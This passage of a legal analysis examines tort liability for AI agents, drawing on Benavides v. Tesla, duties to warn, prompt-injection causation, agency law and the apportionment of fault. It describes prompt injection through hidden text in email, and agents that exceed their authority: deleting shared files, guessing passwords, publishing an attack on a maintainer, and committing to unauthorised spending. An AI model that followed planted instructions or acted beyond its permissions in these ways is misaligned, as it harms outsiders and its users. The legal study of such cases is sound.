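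Autopilot combined Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The driver had to watch the road and stay in control. On that type of road, the cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour, but McGee overrode that limit by pressing the accelerator while the car continued to steer. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but neither alerted McGee nor braked. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency brake.

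Tesla had given McGee warnings at several points:

- Before he first used Autosteer, he had to enable it on the touchscreen while parked and accept that he would pay close attention.
- Each time he turned it on, a message instructed him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.
- When he overrode the cruise control, the display showed that it would not brake. He received that alert about 66 seconds before the crash.
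- Chimes sounded when he seemed inattentive, and repeated lapses led to a "strikeout". He had 23 strikeouts in three months. After one, he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue with Autopilot.
- The electronic owner's manual contained several pages of warnings, including one that drivers should use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads.

Tesla recorded McGee's misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. It also let drivers switch on Autopilot on two-lane county roads, although the manual advised against using it there.

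Before trial, Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to reject the failure-to-warn claim, arguing that every driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious. The name "Autopilot" suggested more autonomy than the car had. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Autopilot safer than human drivers, and in a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. Obviousness depends on what a reasonable person would think, so Tesla's public statements counted even without evidence that McGee had relied on them. A provider that advertises that its agent can run someone's inbox overnight could similarly weaken its argument that everybody knows to check the agent's work.

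Tesla also argued that McGee personally knew the risk. He admitted that he was responsible for the car, but he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom held that a jury could find he did not understand Autopilot's limits. Dana might likewise know that she is responsible for her files and still assume that the agent would recognize a shared folder.

The messages on the car's screen did not satisfy the duty to warn as a matter of law. Florida courts expect a warning to describe the serious harm that misuse can cause, and these messages only described what to do, which made them "more akin to instructions than warnings". The manual mentioned injury and death, and its wording appeared accurate and clear, but McGee had never read it. That would normally defeat the claim, because better wording would not have helped. Florida law makes an exception when the company's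 choices, such as where it put the warning, kept the person from reading it. The plaintiffs' expert testified that the electronic manual was hard to access, so Bloom left the issue to the jury.

She dismissed two other claims. The plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but this claim failed because they had no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from Tesla's intended design. Courts therefore seem less likely to accept Herbosch's proposal to treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, although nobody presented evidence about training data in this case. The claim for negligent misrepresentation failed because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. Outsiders in Florida can therefore sue over inadequate warnings to a user, but they cannot sue for negligent misrepresentation over statements made only to that user.

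Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla blamed a distracted driver at trial. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable. It assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to the driver, McGee, and 33 percent to Tesla, according to Marquette Law School (2025). McGee had settled a separate suit with the plaintiffs.

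Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that the jury valued the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million. The whole compensatory award was about $129 million, of which Tesla owes its 33 percent share:

| Award | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
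| Total | $329 million | about $243 million |

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

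A company that sells a feature can reasonably be asked to guard against the risks the feature creates. An agent with a delete tool, for example, needs protections that a chat assistant does not. The business groups supporting Tesla argue that the verdict punishes a company for adding a safety feature. Their concern is real, because the plaintiffs did not claim that every car needed the three extra safeguards, so Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving Autopilot out. But they overlook how Autopilot may have changed drivers' behavior. Federal safety regulators concluded that its controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, while its capabilities encouraged them to trust it.

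Part of the appeal concerns Florida's limit on punitive damages, which is generally three times compensatory damages. Bloom used the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which gives a limit of $387 million. The Chamber would use only Tesla's $42.57 million share, which gives $127.71 million. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which Florida, Alabama and Georgia also request the lower limit if the court does not throw out the verdict or the punitive award. If Tesla won only on this point, it would still owe about $170 million.

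The Chamber also relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. According to InsideEVs' *Judge Finds Reasonable Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew Autopilot Was Defective*, the trial judge had thought the plaintiff should be able to argue that the warnings in the manual and click-through agreement were inadequate. A warning may therefore help a company avoid punitive damages even if a jury could find the warning inadequate.

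For now, *Benavides* is one jury's verdict under one state's law. An earlier jury cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025). But Electrek reported that Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot suits since the *Benavides* verdict.

### Where to put a warning

Bloom's order lists factors that apply equally well to software, including how dangerous the product is, how forcefully the company words the warning, how burdensome warnings would be, and how likely the warning is to reach the product's users. The last factor makes some places to put a warning better than others.

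A warning in the terms of service is the weakest option. Most users accept the terms without reading them, and a provider that has to cover every product in one document tends to write a general warning, such as OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable". It may still matter as a contract term, but as a safety warning it has the same problem as Tesla's manual.

A notice at set-up reaches users while they are deciding which accounts to connect, so they can respond by leaving one out. It can also describe the particular powers they are about to grant. Its weakness is that it may come long before any harm. Dana might read the notice in September and lose Luis's folder in March, after six months without a problem.

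An alert just before a risky action can include details that nobody knew at set-up. For a payment, it might read: "Pay $640 to Northgate Rentals? You have never paid this company. The request came from an email, not from you. Your bank may be unable to reverse the payment." The software can include the third sentence only if it tracks where the request came from. The alert also has to hold the payment until the user confirms it.

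Providers' current warnings vary in how specific they are. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cautions that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. These statements come near the end of a long announcement and do not describe what could go wrong. Claude Code also has a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions", which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* contrasts with auto mode. A user who types that name gets a warning at the right time, but the word "dangerously" does not identify the danger. A programmer can probably guess that the agent might delete files, but a user without technical experience, such as a wedding planner, would need to be told.

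### A warning for a browsing agent

Suppose a provider offers an agent that can browse the web, read and send email, and make payments. When the user connects the email and payment accounts, the provider could show this:

> **Warning: this agent can send your email and spend your money.** Text hidden in a web page or email can make it send your private messages to a stranger or pay a scammer. You may not get the messages or the money back. Leave "Ask before sending or paying" on. Each time the agent asks, check the recipient and amount.

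The first sentence describes what the agent can do without using technical terms like "prompt injection", which would mean nothing to most users. The second explains how the harm happens, which is what ordinary people are least likely to know. Someone who has learned to avoid suspicious links may assume that merely reading an email is safe, which is not true for an agent.

The third sentence describes the consequence, including that it may be permanent. Without that sentence, the notice would resemble the messages on McGee's screen. The last two sentences explain how the user can reduce the risk. They mention the recipient and the amount because "review carefully" doesn't specify what to check.

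The draft doesn't mention that AI can make mistakes, which users already know, or that the agent might buy the wrong size of shirt, which is a minor risk. If the provider added 12 more risks, fewer people would reach the one about hidden text. The wording also has to match the product. If the agent can make small purchases without approval, the warning must state the spending limit, because otherwise users would reasonably expect to approve every payment.

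### Proving that a better warning would have helped

Luis would still have to show that the missing warning led to the deletion. Dana could testify that she would have disconnected the shared folder if she had known the risk, but that is easy to say after an accident. Some states help plaintiffs by presuming that the user would have followed an adequate warning, unless the defendant shows otherwise.

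Software leaves better evidence of how people respond to a warning than a labeled ladder does. A provider's logs might show that Dana closed the set-up notice after two seconds, which would suggest that clearer wording wouldn't have helped. The same record could support Luis's design claim, especially if most other users closed the notice just as quickly. The provider might also have tested several versions of the deletion screen. If users canceled 30 percent of deletions when the screen mentioned other people's files but only 4 percent when it didn't, Luis would have strong evidence that the wording mattered.

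### Users, businesses and outsiders

The warning naturally goes to the user, because she chooses the agent's permissions and gives it instructions. When a business stands between the provider and the user, under the Restatement's comments, whom the provider must warn depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the business is to pass the warning on, and whether the provider could practically warn the user directly. Drug makers, for example, can usually warn the prescribing doctor instead of each patient.

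An agent's provider will often find it harder to justify relying on an intermediary, because it controls the screen that employees use and can easily warn them directly. Anthropic, for example, promised in October 2026 to email the administrators of business accounts before making auto mode their organization's default. Those administrators can change the setting for everyone. But if the events firm's administrator ignored the email and the provider showed Dana no notice, she might never learn that software had begun approving actions she used to approve herself.

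A model developer that rents its model to a startup may have no contact with the startup's customers and no control over what those customers see on screen, so it may reasonably warn only the startup. That warning should be specific enough for the startup's engineers to act on, such as "The model may guess passwords when it loses access to an account."

Outsiders are the hardest to protect with warnings. The provider could perhaps warn Luis, because the storage service records who shares the folder. It cannot warn a stranger whose confidential email is in Dana's inbox, just as Tesla could not have warned two people standing beside a parked car.

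Florida courts let bystanders sue a company for failing to warn someone else. Bloom cites a case in which a woman sued the manufacturer of paint used at her workplace, arguing that it should have warned the painters that mixing the paint could harm nearby people's breathing. But the case is also a leading authority for the rule that a failure-to-warn claim fails if the warning went unread, so a bystander can lose because someone else didn't read the label.

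This is a strong reason to protect outsiders through design. A trash folder would protect Luis even if Dana ignored every warning.

### Warnings after release

Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third)* can require a warning after the sale. A seller must provide one if a reasonable seller would, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
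- It can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden.

The second and third conditions often excuse the maker of a ten-year-old ladder because it doesn't know who owns the ladder now. An agent provider can reach its customers through their accounts, by email, or on the screen they open every day. If a provider learned from an incident like the one at PocketOS that its agent searches unrelated files for access tokens, it could alert every affected customer the same day. Not every state recognizes a duty to warn after sale, but where one does, a provider would have little excuse for failing to send that alert.

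The Restatement sets a narrower duty to repair than to warn. Under section 11, a seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless the government orders a recall or the seller starts one voluntarily. A plaintiff could argue that this distinction makes little sense for an agent running on the provider's own servers. The provider supplies the agent again at every session and can change it without asking customers to send anything back. On that view, each new version needs a reasonable design and adequate warnings of its own. Courts have not yet settled this question for agents.

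Updates can also make an old warning wrong. Suppose Dana agreed in September to use an agent that asked her before every deletion. If a November update let software approve deletions instead, the notice she received in September no longer describes the product.

### How people respond to approval requests

The best published evidence on whether people pay attention to an agent's permission requests comes from Anthropic. The company announced in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, gave the figure as 93 percent. These high rates do not prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe and an attentive person would approve them too.

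In Anthropic's more informative experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

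The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default. A programmer's command is also harder to read than a payment request with a name and an amount. Claude Code users are more selective about larger decisions and reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, although many of them probably preferred a different approach rather than noticed a danger.

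Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that it missed, so using both checks would have caught 943. However, the danger was clear from the commands themselves. No classifier could detect that a neglected folder held Luis's only copies unless something in the account revealed it.

In the earlier example of a million deletions a month, asking users to confirm the irreversible ones was worthwhile only if they caught at least 18 percent of the errors. If they caught 13.6 percent, the step would cost $2,800 and save about $2,200. A provider could cite Anthropic's data to defend leaving the step out, but it could not then rely on approval screens as its main protection. Holding deleted files for 30 days would still pay for itself.

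The results also bear on an older argument about whether extra warnings do harm. Rheingold and Feinglass defended the traditional duty to warn partly because a warning costs very little even in marginal cases, while the social harm from "information overload" is hard to determine. The Chamber, however, argues in its brief that warnings about commonsense risks lead consumers to ignore warnings altogether. For repeated prompts, Anthropic's data support the Chamber's view, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. The data provide much less evidence about a single well-placed notice at set-up.

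### When a safer design is available

Under the *Restatement (Second)*, from 1965, a seller could assume that people would read and follow its warnings, and a product that was safe if they did so was not defective. The *Restatement (Third)* rejects that approach. If a company can reasonably design a risk out of a product, a warning that leaves much of the risk in place is not enough. According to its comments, warnings may not reach users, and some users may be inattentive or have little motivation to comply. Where no reasonable safer design exists, an adequate warning is normally enough.

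A provider that warns Dana about shared folders, but could hold deleted files for 30 days at little cost, can therefore still face a design claim, which it would defend under the risk-utility test. The warning still counts under that test because it may reduce accidents. An undo feature cannot help with a sent email, so a clear warning and a request for approval before sending may be the most the provider can reasonably offer.

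The main counterargument is that adults should be free to accept risks they understand. Ausness treats personal autonomy and consumer choice as interests that can sometimes outweigh safety. Herbosch thinks it would be wrong to blame only the developer when, for example, someone replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. If developers had to pay for every misuse by users who knew the risks, they might withhold imperfect but useful tools.

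Hylton (2013) makes a related argument that when a danger is open and obvious, buyers can choose a safer product that is equally useful, and the dangerous one loses customers. Liability matters more when a product's benefits are visible but its risks are hidden. A programmer who deliberately turns off permission checks on an isolated machine faces something close to an obvious danger. Dana's situation is closer to a hidden risk, because she can see a tidy folder list on the first day but may not discover how the agent treats shared files until one is gone.

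A provider could account for the difference between these two users by keeping safeguards on by default and letting users turn some of them off after a specific warning. Dana could then choose immediate deletion for her own files. The provider should still hold shared files for 30 days, because Dana cannot accept the risk on Luis's behalf.

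## How blame is divided among attackers, businesses, users and developers

More than one party usually contributes to a wrong deletion. In Luis's case, the provider didn't include a trash folder, Dana gave a vague instruction, and a model developer trained the model that chose which folder to delete. An employer or a criminal may have contributed too. A court has to decide which of them legally caused the loss and how much each should pay.

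### Factual cause and legal cause

Most courts test factual cause by asking whether the harm would have happened even if the defendant had taken proper care. Luis would compare what happened with what would have happened if the provider had kept deleted files for 30 days and nothing else had changed. If Dana would have emptied the trash the next morning, the missing trash folder did not cause Luis's loss.

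A loss can have many factual causes, so the provider's omission can still be one of them even though Dana's instruction was vague. Luis also does not have to explain how the model works internally. In *AI Tort Liability* (2025), retired judge MacKenzie compares AI cases with cases about chemical exposure and drug side effects, where plaintiffs need only show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm.

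The test gives the wrong answer when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose Dana's agent and a caterer's agent both delete the folder in the same minute. Each provider could say that the pictures would have disappeared even without its agent, so courts treat both agents as causes.

Legal cause, also called proximate cause, limits liability. The *Restatement (Third)* volume on physical and emotional harm restricts liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Providing a delete tool with no safeguards is careless because the tool may destroy files. If Luis crashes his car while rushing home to look for a backup, the provider is a factual cause of the crash but probably not a legal one.

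Providers may argue that nobody could have foreseen the unusual steps that led an agent to cause harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects developers to make this argument and thinks that accepting it would misplace responsibility. Courts can avoid the problem by asking only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as they do for design defects. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, agrees that this helps to establish a duty of care but points out that it does not show how to divide the fault. The provider, the developer and Dana could all have foreseen that an agent might delete the wrong folder.

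### When a criminal plants the instructions

Suppose the events firm that employs Dana uses an agent to handle its email. An extortionist sends an invoice containing hidden instructions to delete every shared folder. The agent deletes them, and Luis loses his pictures. The provider will argue that the crime was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier careless party of liability.

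Under the *Restatement (Second)*, a defendant remains liable for a third person's act, even a criminal one, if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its master keys on an unattended desk cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar who uses them. Similarly, the reason to install an injection filter is that attackers plant instructions for AI agents to follow. These attacks are now so well known that a provider would struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable.

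Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, take a similar view of people who use chatbots to defame others. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that designers are responsible for foreseeable misuse because a reasonable designer would know that some people will attempt it.

The provider might also cite the general rule that nobody has to protect strangers from criminals. That rule mainly helps defendants who did nothing to create the danger. Here the provider supplied the software that carried out the deletion. Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, releasing a product that creates a foreseeable risk can be enough to establish a duty of care.

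Luis would still have to prove that a reasonable safeguard would probably have stopped this attack. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 suggest what the evidence might look like. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, filters prevented roughly three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If Luis's case resembled that test, a filter would more likely than not have stopped the attack. In the screen-control test, filters made no difference, so that result would not support his claim.

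Testing the actual email would give much better evidence than these averages. An expert could run the extortionist's text many times through the filter the agent lacked and count how often it gets past. The provider could answer that a persistent criminal would have sent other versions until one worked, as the automated attacker in Anthropic's coding test usually did. That answer is less convincing if the extortionist sent only one email, or if Luis bases his claim on the lack of a trash folder, which would have saved the pictures however many emails arrived.

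Some later crimes will be too remote from the provider's failure to make it liable. If the agent had also sent the firm's messages to the extortionist, who read in them that Luis was abroad and then burgled his studio, a court might hold the provider liable for the exposed messages but not for the stolen cameras.

An attack can also succeed without the provider being at fault. If the provider had kept its filters current, restricted the agent's permissions and made deletions reversible, a negligence claim over a new kind of attack should fail, even though the general risk of attack was well known.

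### When a user turns off the safeguards

Suppose instead that Dana got tired of approving deletions, turned off the confirmation step and gave her agent full access to her storage. Manufacturers generally have to design for misuse they can foresee, so describing her choice as misuse would not necessarily excuse the provider. A provider can easily foresee that customers will turn off confirmation if the settings menu lets them, and it may have records of how many do.

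Misuse is a stronger defense when the user did something the provider could not reasonably have expected. If Dana had altered the agent's software to remove a limit that no setting could turn off, or had given the agent a stolen administrator password, a court could find that her conduct was the only legal cause of the loss. Courts make this finding only when the conduct is extraordinary.

More often, the user's carelessness reduces what she can recover. Jurors would look at what Dana knew and how easily she could have avoided the harm. Her share of the fault would increase if she clicked "Turn off anyway" on a screen that read "Your agent will permanently delete files, including other people's, without asking", while a switch labeled "Fast mode" would increase the provider's share. Jurors would also consider why she turned the interruptions off, because a provider that interrupts its users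 60 times in a morning gives them good reason to do so.

A user's responsibility also depends on how reliable the technology is. Ayres and Balkin argue that people who ask chatbots for damaging claims about others must currently check the results, but may one day reasonably rely on systems that seldom make things up. By the same reasoning, a programmer who gave an experimental agent full access in 2024 took a more obvious risk than someone who leaves a well-tested consumer agent on its default settings.

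Giving an agent broad access can also harm people who had no say in the decision. Yao describes a report from February 2026 in which a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The operator had reportedly given the agent wide freedom to find bugs, respond to people and write blog posts, and had not read the post before it appeared. The maintainer could blame the operator for failing to supervise the agent and the provider for letting it publish without approval.

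A user's misuse does not bar an outsider's claim against the provider unless the misuse was the only legal cause of the harm. In *Benavides*, the jury put most of the responsibility on the driver but still held Tesla liable to the victims.

### When a business connects a general model to dangerous tools

A startup might rent a language model, connect it to a chemical plant's pumps and sell the result as an agent. As the provider, the startup is responsible for the finished product. The company that trained the model is like the maker of a valve or an electric motor, who sells one part to many manufacturers and may know little about what they build.

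Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)* on products, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Giving the manufacturer general technical advice does not by itself count as substantial participation. Garcia's claim against Google survived on the substantial participation ground.

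California's supreme court drew a similar line in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). It held that the makers of pumps and valves used on Navy ships were not liable for asbestos in other companies' parts, because their own products had not contributed substantially to the harm and they had not participated substantially in creating a harmful combination.

Dividing blame for an agent often means separating a fault in the model from a fault in what the startup built around it. If the model tends to guess passwords whenever it loses access, as one of Anthropic's did after faulty training exercises, a plaintiff could call that a defect in the component, because it could make many different products dangerous. If the startup let the model open a valve without a pressure limit or an operator's approval, the missing safeguard is a defect in the finished agent. A model suitable for drafting letters is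 not defective just because a customer connected it to a pump.

The developer's legal position weakens as it becomes more involved, for example if it recommends the permissions, supplies the software that runs the commands, or sends engineers to test the pump controls. A developer that hosts the model can also see the startup's requests, whereas a valve maker cannot see its valves after it sells them. If those requests plainly showed an agent running chemical equipment without supervision, a plaintiff would argue that the developer should have warned the startup or cut off its access. Courts have not yet decided whether a developer must look for customers who do this. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot monitor the people who use it.

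Ayres and Balkin describe a similar supply chain, in which one company trains a model, another adjusts it for a particular use and a third offers it to the public. They would base each company's duty on its role. The plant that installs the agent also has duties. MacKenzie suggests a deployer can be negligent if it picks an unsuitable system, fails to train its staff or lets the system run without adequate oversight.

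### California Civil Code section 1714.46

Any of these companies might try to blame the agent itself. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" after the chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a discount afterward. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's state senators. The briefing adds that no defendant is known to have succeeded with such a defense.

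Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prevents defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. It applies when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm and the defendant "developed, modified, or used" it. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* prohibits such a defendant from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rule covers model developers, providers and deployers, and it would also prevent Dana from defending herself against Luis by saying that the agent acted on its own.

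Subdivision (c) leaves a defendant free to present:

- Evidence about causation. A provider can show that a storage fault destroyed the folder, or that the missing safeguard would have made no difference.
- Evidence about foreseeability. It can argue that a reasonable company could not have anticipated this kind of harm.
- Evidence of other people's comparative fault. It can blame the attacker, the deployer, the developer or the injured person.
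- Any other affirmative defense, meaning a legal reason to avoid liability even if the plaintiff's case is otherwise sound. Examples include a missed filing deadline and a valid agreement to accept a risk.

The legislature added this list after two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that judges might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The wording treats evidence about causation as part of an affirmative defense, which is slightly awkward because the plaintiff normally has to prove causation. Legislators probably didn't mean to reverse that burden in a clause that protects defendants.

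The law bars a provider from using its agent's independence as an excuse in itself. The provider may still prove that the agent did something unforeseeable and that no reasonable safeguard would have prevented it. Some summaries overstate the law's effect. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), for example, describes it as barring defendants from arguing that the AI itself caused the harm. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* more accurately calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

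The section also does not create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable. Its most practical effect may be on how jurors divide fault. A defendant may blame "any other person or entity", but an AI agent is probably neither. A provider therefore should not be able to ask jurors to assign, for example, 30 percent of the fault to the agent and leave that share of the damages unpaid.

### Treating the agent like an employee

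Luis would have an easier case if courts treated an agent as its owner's employee. Under a doctrine called *respondeat superior*, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. If a human assistant at the events firm had carelessly deleted the folder, Luis could sue the firm without having to show that its managers were at fault.

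The doctrine works only if the employee did something wrongful, and software cannot be careless in the way a person can. Ayres and Balkin, who describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions," would solve this problem with objective standards. They would judge a program's conduct by what a reasonable person would have done, then hold the people and companies behind the program responsible. In their view, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one, so the events firm could not avoid liability for a blunder by assigning the work to software.

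This argument about deployers is persuasive, but it may not help a plaintiff who wants to sue the provider. Dana or her firm gives the agent its tasks, so the user is the most natural employer. Full vicarious liability could make Dana pay for a flaw she could not see or fix. To hold the provider liable, Luis would have to treat it as an employer too, or sue over the agent's design. Ayres and Balkin themselves compare negligent design and training to a defective product, which makes the risk-utility test relevant again.

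### Mobley v. Workday

The legal agent in *Mobley v. Workday* is a company, though people often cite the case as authority for treating AI as an agent. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that he applied for more than 100 positions at companies using Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

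Federal laws against employment discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent, because its customers had delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. It did not matter that Workday allegedly did this job with software. Lin contrasted Workday with a spreadsheet maker, which takes no part in deciding whom to hire even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40.

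Lin worried that otherwise nobody might be liable. She asked about a vendor that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges without its customers' knowledge. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening.

The order decided only a motion to dismiss. It allowed Mobley to proceed with his claims that the tools disproportionately excluded people by race, age and disability. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, his theory that Workday was an employment agency, and a state-law claim, though he could revise the last of these.

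On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. She held that Workday would be directly liable for its own regulated activities, whether or not its customers were liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

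No court has found that the tools discriminated. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a group, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and to reject broader class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The class-action hearing is due in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

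*Mobley* helps plaintiffs because the vendor, Workday, could not avoid the case by describing itself as just a software supplier. However, the reasoning depends on statutes that mention agents, so it does not make an AI agent's provider liable for a lost folder. The case also differs from *respondeat superior*, under which a principal is liable for its agent's wrong, because Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday, the agent, for its own role.

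### Objections from agency law

Agency law assumes that a principal can be identified and has a right to control the agent. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues object that the trainer, host, application developer and user all shape an AI agent's behavior, and none has the control the law expects of a principal. An outsider can also take over the agent with planted text, as the extortionist did. In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) thinks hidden principals undermine the aims of agency law but would adapt the doctrine rather than abandon it.

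Employers are usually not liable when an employee leaves the job to do something personal, which lawyers call a frolic. Cheong and colleagues doubt that this limit can work for software, which does not get drunk or run private errands. An incident in Davos illustrates the difficulty. According to Yao, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The agent had no motive of its own and was still pursuing his goal, but he had not authorized the expense. Yao would look for the point where the agent departed from the task without asking for approval.

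The threat of liability also cannot make the agent more careful, because it has no money or reputation to lose. Kolt (2026) adds that monitoring and incentives may fail with agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Technical controls may compensate for some of this. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarizes Deven Desai and Mark Riedl's argument that the infrastructure connecting AI agents to developers already constrains the agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents.

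Few of these scholars want to make the agent a defendant. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can attribute an agent's conduct to people and companies without making it a legal person. Cheong and colleagues keep the idea behind *respondeat superior*, that liability should rest with whoever can best manage the risk, but prefer to apply it through duties for each company in the supply chain. That approach suits missing safeguards better than an employment analogy does, because it focuses on who could have added them.

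### Dividing a $100,000 loss

In the example of the extortionist's email, suppose replacing Luis's pictures costs $100,000 and a court is willing to compensate the whole loss. Jurors assign 45 percent of the fault to the provider for the missing trash folder, 15 percent to the events firm for granting broad access, 30 percent to the extortionist, and 10 percent to Luis, who kept no other copy. Luis can recover at most $90,000 because his own share of the fault is deducted.

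Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint liability, Luis can collect the full $90,000 from any defendant, which can then seek contributions from the others. If nobody can find the extortionist, the provider and the firm split the extortionist's $30,000 share under joint liability in proportion to their own shares, three to one.

| | Provider pays | Events firm pays | Luis bears |
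|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $45,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Several liability, firm bankrupt | $45,000 | $0 | $55,000 |
| Joint liability | $67,500 | $22,500 | $10,000 |
| Joint liability, firm bankrupt | $90,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

The jury assigns the same percentages in every row. Under joint liability, the provider, rather than Luis, bears the risk that another wrongdoer is missing or bankrupt. This makes joint liability especially valuable to victims of prompt injection.

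States differ on which rule applies. California generally uses joint liability for economic losses such as replacement costs, and several liability for pain and suffering. Florida has largely abolished joint liability, so Tesla owed only its own 33 percent of the compensatory damages in *Benavides*. The *Restatement (Third)* volume on apportionment proposes that a defendant that failed to guard against a specific intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Under that rule, the provider could owe up to $75,000.

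The plaintiff's own share of the blame can matter even more. Suppose Dana had turned off confirmations, lost $100,000 worth of her own work and received 60 percent of the blame. She could recover $40,000 from the provider in California or New York, which reduce damages in proportion to the plaintiff's fault. In most other states she would get nothing, because her share exceeds half. A few states, including Virginia and North Carolina, generally bar a negligence claim if the plaintiff was careless at all.

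Companies can also use contracts to divide these amounts differently. For example, a startup might require the model developer to reimburse it for damages caused by the model. This agreement would not reduce what Luis can claim. PYMNTS quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit as saying that contracts between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators".

### Missing logs

Jurors can divide the fault sensibly only if they know what happened. A good log would record the hidden text in the invoice, the permissions the firm had granted, the model version, and whether anyone approved the deletion. If the log showed that the firm's administrator had turned off a default confirmation step the day before, the firm's share of the fault might rise from 15 to 40 percent. If it showed instead that the agent skipped a confirmation step that was still on, the provider would bear most of the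 blame.

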